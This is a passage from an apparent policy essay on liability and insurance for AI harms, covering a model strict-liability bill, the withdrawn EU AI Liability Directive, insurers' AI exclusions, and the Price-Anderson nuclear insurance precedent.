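The most detailed of these texts is Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill that legislators could adopt. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of causing such harm. It does not cover single-task tools, such as the stroke system, or companies that deploy frontier models.

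Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and developers could not argue that a model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them. Contracts that made customers reimburse the developer would be void, so a frontier developer could not pass the loss to a hospital or a small software company.

The bill would go beyond existing strict liability for dangerous activities, which courts typically do not apply to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that others had modified.

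The bill could reach further than its title suggests because its thresholds apply to any 12-month period as well as to single events. Claimants might qualify if they could prove that one chatbot had caused 100 suicides in a year. But if an accident killed 99 people, their families would have only the ordinary claims.

The thresholds also limit the bill to the harms most likely to exceed a company's assets, and the institute's summary lists no requirement to carry insurance. In the earlier example, the bill would make the developer liable for the $50 billion of harm, but the developer would still decline the precaution. Victims could recover from any developer in the chain, but this helps only if another developer can pay.

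#### A trigger based on capability

*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a framework that would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The proposal is only an outline, but its choice of trigger matters. Computing power, another possible trigger, is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A trigger based on ability would give direct legal force to evaluations like those of Britain's AI Security Institute. It would also give developers a reason to prompt their models poorly during testing, so an independent body would have to run the tests.

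#### The European Union's abandoned directive

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Under the proposal, claims would still have depended on fault rather than strict liability, but disclosure orders and presumptions would have helped claimants.

On 22 October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over AI liability in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants an act that covers testing and development. Her party also wants AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full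 set of rules.

The division does not entirely follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute includes Axel Voss, a centre-right German, among the members who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has repeatedly taken Kokalari's view.

Kokalari's argument is reasonable as far as prevention goes, but neither the AI Act nor the new product liability law would compensate a company whose servers an agent damaged during a test. Reviving the 2022 text would not give van Sparrentak what she wants, though, because the company would still need to show that the developer was at fault.

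### How insurers could put a price on assurance

A requirement to carry insurance would address the limited-assets problem. If the developer in the earlier example had to insure the full $50 billion, a fair premium would be about $500 million. The $100 million precaution would reduce the premium to $250 million, so the developer would take it. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, and only if victims can claim. In comments on a Californian report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear their own costs without liability, because a company does not need cover for losses it never has to pay.

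In the earlier example of a company whose agents complete a million tasks, a check of 3,000 tasks that found no failures could not rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. If an average failure costs $500, claims could reach $500,000. Finding no failures in 30,000 tasks would lower this upper figure to $50,000. At $5 a task, the additional checks would cost $135,000. A cautious insurer that charged for the upper figure could offer a discount of up to $450,000, so the company would gain by paying for the checks. In practice, insurers charge something between their best estimate and the worst plausible case, so the discount would be smaller.

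Insurers can also set conditions, such as requiring the company to keep logs or have a person approve payments. A deductible makes the company pay the first part of each loss, so it keeps some incentive to be careful. An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy.

Insuring AI systems is risky when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, claims will average $100 million a year and rarely exceed $200 million. If they all use the same model and a bad update would make them all fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer will owe $10 billion once in a hundred years on average.

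#### What policies cover

Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One version removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation from a general liability policy, while another removes it only for claims such as defamation. If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the resulting toxic gas injured them, the shop would be covered under the second version but not the first. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion that applies to any use of AI, for some policies that protect directors and professional firms.

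Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays when a system performs worse than the insurer expected from an initial assessment. Such a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent, but not just because an expected error turned out to be expensive. A hospital whose stroke system missed 40 strokes, exactly as many as forecast, would therefore need different insurance for the patients' claims.

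Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government action to strengthen the insurance market so that insurance speeds up AI adoption instead of slowing it. Slower adoption is not always a loss, because an insurer may refuse to cover a dangerous system. But an insurer that excludes every use of AI treats well-tested and poorly tested systems alike, which gives companies no reason to improve. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) links uncertainty over coverage to the growing number of AI laws.

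The largest AI developers have little insurance compared with the losses that could follow from the catastrophes legislators discuss. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 1 per cent of a $50 billion loss.

### The nuclear precedent

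American nuclear operators faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since amended several times and extended in 2024 to run until 2065. The operator of each large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator pays up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments. The country has roughly 95 reactors, so the two layers together provide about $15 billion.

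Under the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear operator gives up most of its defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence. In return, the Act caps what the industry owes. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if damages exceed the cap, but has not guaranteed it. The worst American accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, too little to draw on the second layer of coverage, which reactor operators fund jointly.

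The shared layer gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the institute's ratings when setting property insurance premiums. Fear of closure and stricter regulation probably motivated operators at least as much as the shared liability.

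A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If five frontier developers had to provide $15 billion between them, each would owe $3 billion for a rival's accident. That would give them a strong reason to inspect each other's safety work, but they compete much more directly than power stations in different states do and would hesitate to show each other their models. The precedent's cap on payments is less attractive. If the law capped payments at $15 billion, a strictly liable developer facing the 1 per cent risk of $50 billion in harm would again decline the $100 million precaution, however rich it was.

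### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can increase accidents, because insured customers have less to lose, but it can also reduce them. Some of the best evidence for a reduction concerns underground fuel tanks. Michigan used to have a state fund that paid to clean up leaks and did not charge riskier filling stations more. When the state ended the fund, station owners had to rely on private insurers, which charged according to the age and design of the tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent.

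Studies of other kinds of insurance are less encouraging. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that American laws requiring car insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers but increased road deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell and buy liability insurance for company directors, and found that insurers did little to monitor how their customers behaved. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue more generally that insurers often lack the information or the financial incentive to act as regulators.

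Fuel tanks were practical to insure because there were thousands of them, leaks were common enough for insurers to estimate the risk, and owners could replace old tanks with safer ones. Hospital software and customer-service agents could become similarly insurable as claims accumulate. An insurer of frontier developers, however, would have only a few customers and no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. It would depend on the same evaluations and safety cases that regulators find hard to judge, and would have to decide how much to charge for risks they don't cover.
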